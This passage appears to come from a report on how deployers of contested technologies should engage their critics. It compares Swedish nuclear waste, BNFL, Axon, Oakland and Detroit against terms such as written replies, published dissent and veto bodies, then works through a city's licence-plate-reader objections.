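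Replying in writing to every objection keeps a deployer from answering only the easy ones. In Sweden's court process, SKB (2023) answered objections to a later application in writing and attached a list of commitments. Replies can still be vague about what the deployer will do, as some were after BNFL's dialogue. In a useful reply, the deployer says whether it accepts the objection, gives the reason, and names who will fix the problem and by what date. Deployers can answer duplicates together so that a campaign can't overwhelm them with identical letters.

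Published dissent lets outsiders see a disagreement before it becomes a scandal. Axon's board had not yet published its objections to armed drones when the company announced its plan for schools. In Sweden, anyone could read that the court had doubts about the canister and that SSM was more confident. Some members may speak less freely if their views are public, so a committee could publish minority opinions without names.

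It matters whether the deployer and its critics have agreed beforehand what happens if the deployer bypasses the process. When Axon did so, its board members' only remedy was to resign. Oakland left out the penalties its committee wanted, whereas Detroit's critics can go back to court. A simple consequence for a private company would be to free the critics from confidentiality and suspend the disputed release until they have reviewed it.

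Finally, some body other than the deployer needs the power to delay or refuse deployment. SKB had to satisfy a government that could say no and a municipality that probably could too, whereas BNFL and Axon were free to reject the advice they received. Such a body can be wrong, and delay has drawbacks, particularly when the existing arrangement is also dangerous. Sweden's spent fuel, for example, stays in temporary storage until the repository opens.

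### Comparing the cases

The table shows which terms each case met.

| Term | Cooling hearing | Oakland | Detroit | BNFL | Axon | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision still open | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Access to documents | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Money without control | No | No | No | Partly | Unclear | Until 2023 |
| Statement of non-endorsement | Not needed | Partly | Not needed | Unclear | Partly | Not needed |
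| Written replies | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Unclear | Yes |
| Published dissent | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Late | Yes |
| Agreed consequence | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Body able to delay or refuse | Partly | Council | Court | No | No | Yes |
| Main gain | Open record, perhaps earlier limits | Smaller center, rules | Arrest limits, audit | Plutonium study | Years without face matching | More evidence on canisters |

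"Not needed" means that the critics were openly on the other side of a hearing or lawsuit, so nobody could mistake them for supporters.

Sweden's opponents got no change to the canister, although Sweden met the most terms. Axon met few of them but kept face matching out of its cameras for years. The terms make a good objection harder to ignore, but they can't make a deployer's design worse or guarantee that critics will win.

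Six cases are too few to show which terms matter most. They are also unusual, because each left a good record, usually through a hearing, a lawsuit or a public quarrel. Critics who settled a problem quietly with a company, or gave up early, left much less to study. Several terms also tend to occur together. Governments license nuclear plants, for example, so a nuclear case often has published documents, written replies and a body that can refuse a license.

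### A city buys licence-plate readers

Suppose a city wants to lease sixty licence-plate readers, but its council has not yet signed the contract. A local group that wants no readers at all sends ten objections. The city can sort the objections by what would settle each one.

An objection points to a defect if it describes a way the system fails by the city's own standards. It proposes a condition if the city could accept it and still run the program while giving something up. It opposes the program's purpose if it would still apply if the cameras worked perfectly and everyone obeyed the rules.

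| Objection | Kind | What the city does |
|---|---|---|
| The cameras misread plates, and officers stop cars without checking | Defect | Make officers compare the photo with the plate number first |
| The policy says 30 days, but the software keeps data for 90 | Defect | Change the setting and test that deletion works |
| The search form accepts "investigation" as a reason | Defect | Require a case number and an offence |
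| Officers who leave the force keep working logins | Defect | Close the accounts on the day they leave |
| Keep data for 3 days, not 30 | Condition | Accept or reject, with reasons |
| Make outside agencies get a warrant | Condition | Accept or reject, with reasons |
| Put no cameras near clinics or places of worship | Condition | Accept or reject, with reasons |
| End the program after two years unless the council renews it | Condition | Accept or reject, with reasons |
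| Police should not record the journeys of people they don't suspect | Purpose | Put it to the council |
| The city should spend the money on street lighting instead | Purpose | Put it to the council |

The police can check the first objection with arithmetic. Suppose the cameras read 200,000 plates a day and misread 2% of them, or 4,000. If one misread plate in a thousand matches a wanted car, the system sends four false alerts a day. If it also sends ten correct alerts a day, almost three alerts in ten are wrong. Officers who compare the photo with the number before stopping anyone might catch nine errors in ten, which would leave about three wrongful stops a week.

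Setting conditions requires both evidence and judgment. To decide between keeping plate data for 3 days and for 30, the council could ask how many cases last year depended on data more than three days old. If there were only two, the shorter limit would hinder the police very little. If there were two hundred, council members would have to weigh those cases against everyone's privacy, and they should do that themselves instead of leaving it to the police.

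The police should not sort the list alone, because they could label an awkward defect an objection to the purpose and ignore it. In the cooling hearing, the board's limits on scope excluded the causes of accidents, which turned out to matter. The group should see the labels and be able to challenge them before the council.

Some objections belong under two headings. If the police deleted within minutes every plate that didn't match a wanted car, they would partly meet the objection to recording innocent people's journeys, and the group might welcome the change. But the cameras would still photograph every driver, so the group could keep opposing them without contradicting itself.

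### Who decides about the purpose

No test can settle whether police should photograph every passing car, because people can agree on all the facts about the cameras and still disagree about whether to use them. The police have a stake in the answer and the opponents do not speak for the whole city, so neither should decide. Voters can choose council members who share their view, legislators can ban or allow the practice, and courts can decide whether it violates a right. The police can help by giving the council the objection in the opponents' own words. They should not report that they have "addressed" it by keeping the data for fewer days.

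This is harder for a private company. Nobody had to approve Axon's plan for Taser drones before the company announced it, and the same is often true of a new AI model. A company can pass the objection on to lawmakers and make sure it never presents a critic's advice on safeguards as consent to the product. If it lobbies against a law on the subject, it should tell its critics, who may prefer to spend their time on the law.

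### When not to invite opponents

A deployer should not invite opponents to discuss a decision it has already made. British environmental groups walked out of the 2007 nuclear consultation because they believed the government had already made up its mind. It is more honest to announce the decision, explain it and expect protests or a lawsuit. The deployer can still ask opponents for help with a later decision, such as how to monitor the program, if it says plainly that the earlier one is closed.

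A deployer should also hold back from inviting critics if it cannot show them enough to check anything, or if nobody in the meeting has the authority or budget to fix a fault. An invitation that requires an opponent to drop a lawsuit or stop campaigning fails her test of productive engagement. So does one whose real purpose is to impress a wavering council, because it uses her reputation and ignores what she knows.

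Some faults are too urgent to take to a committee first. If engineers discover that a reactor's backup pump won't start, they should shut the reactor down and tell the critics afterwards. Testers may also need security clearance to see information that could help someone attack the system, and few campaigners have it.

A deployer that cannot offer opponents decent terms can still publish its documents, answer letters and respond fully at hearings. If an opponent turns down an invitation, the deployer should read what she has already published before assuming she has nothing to report.
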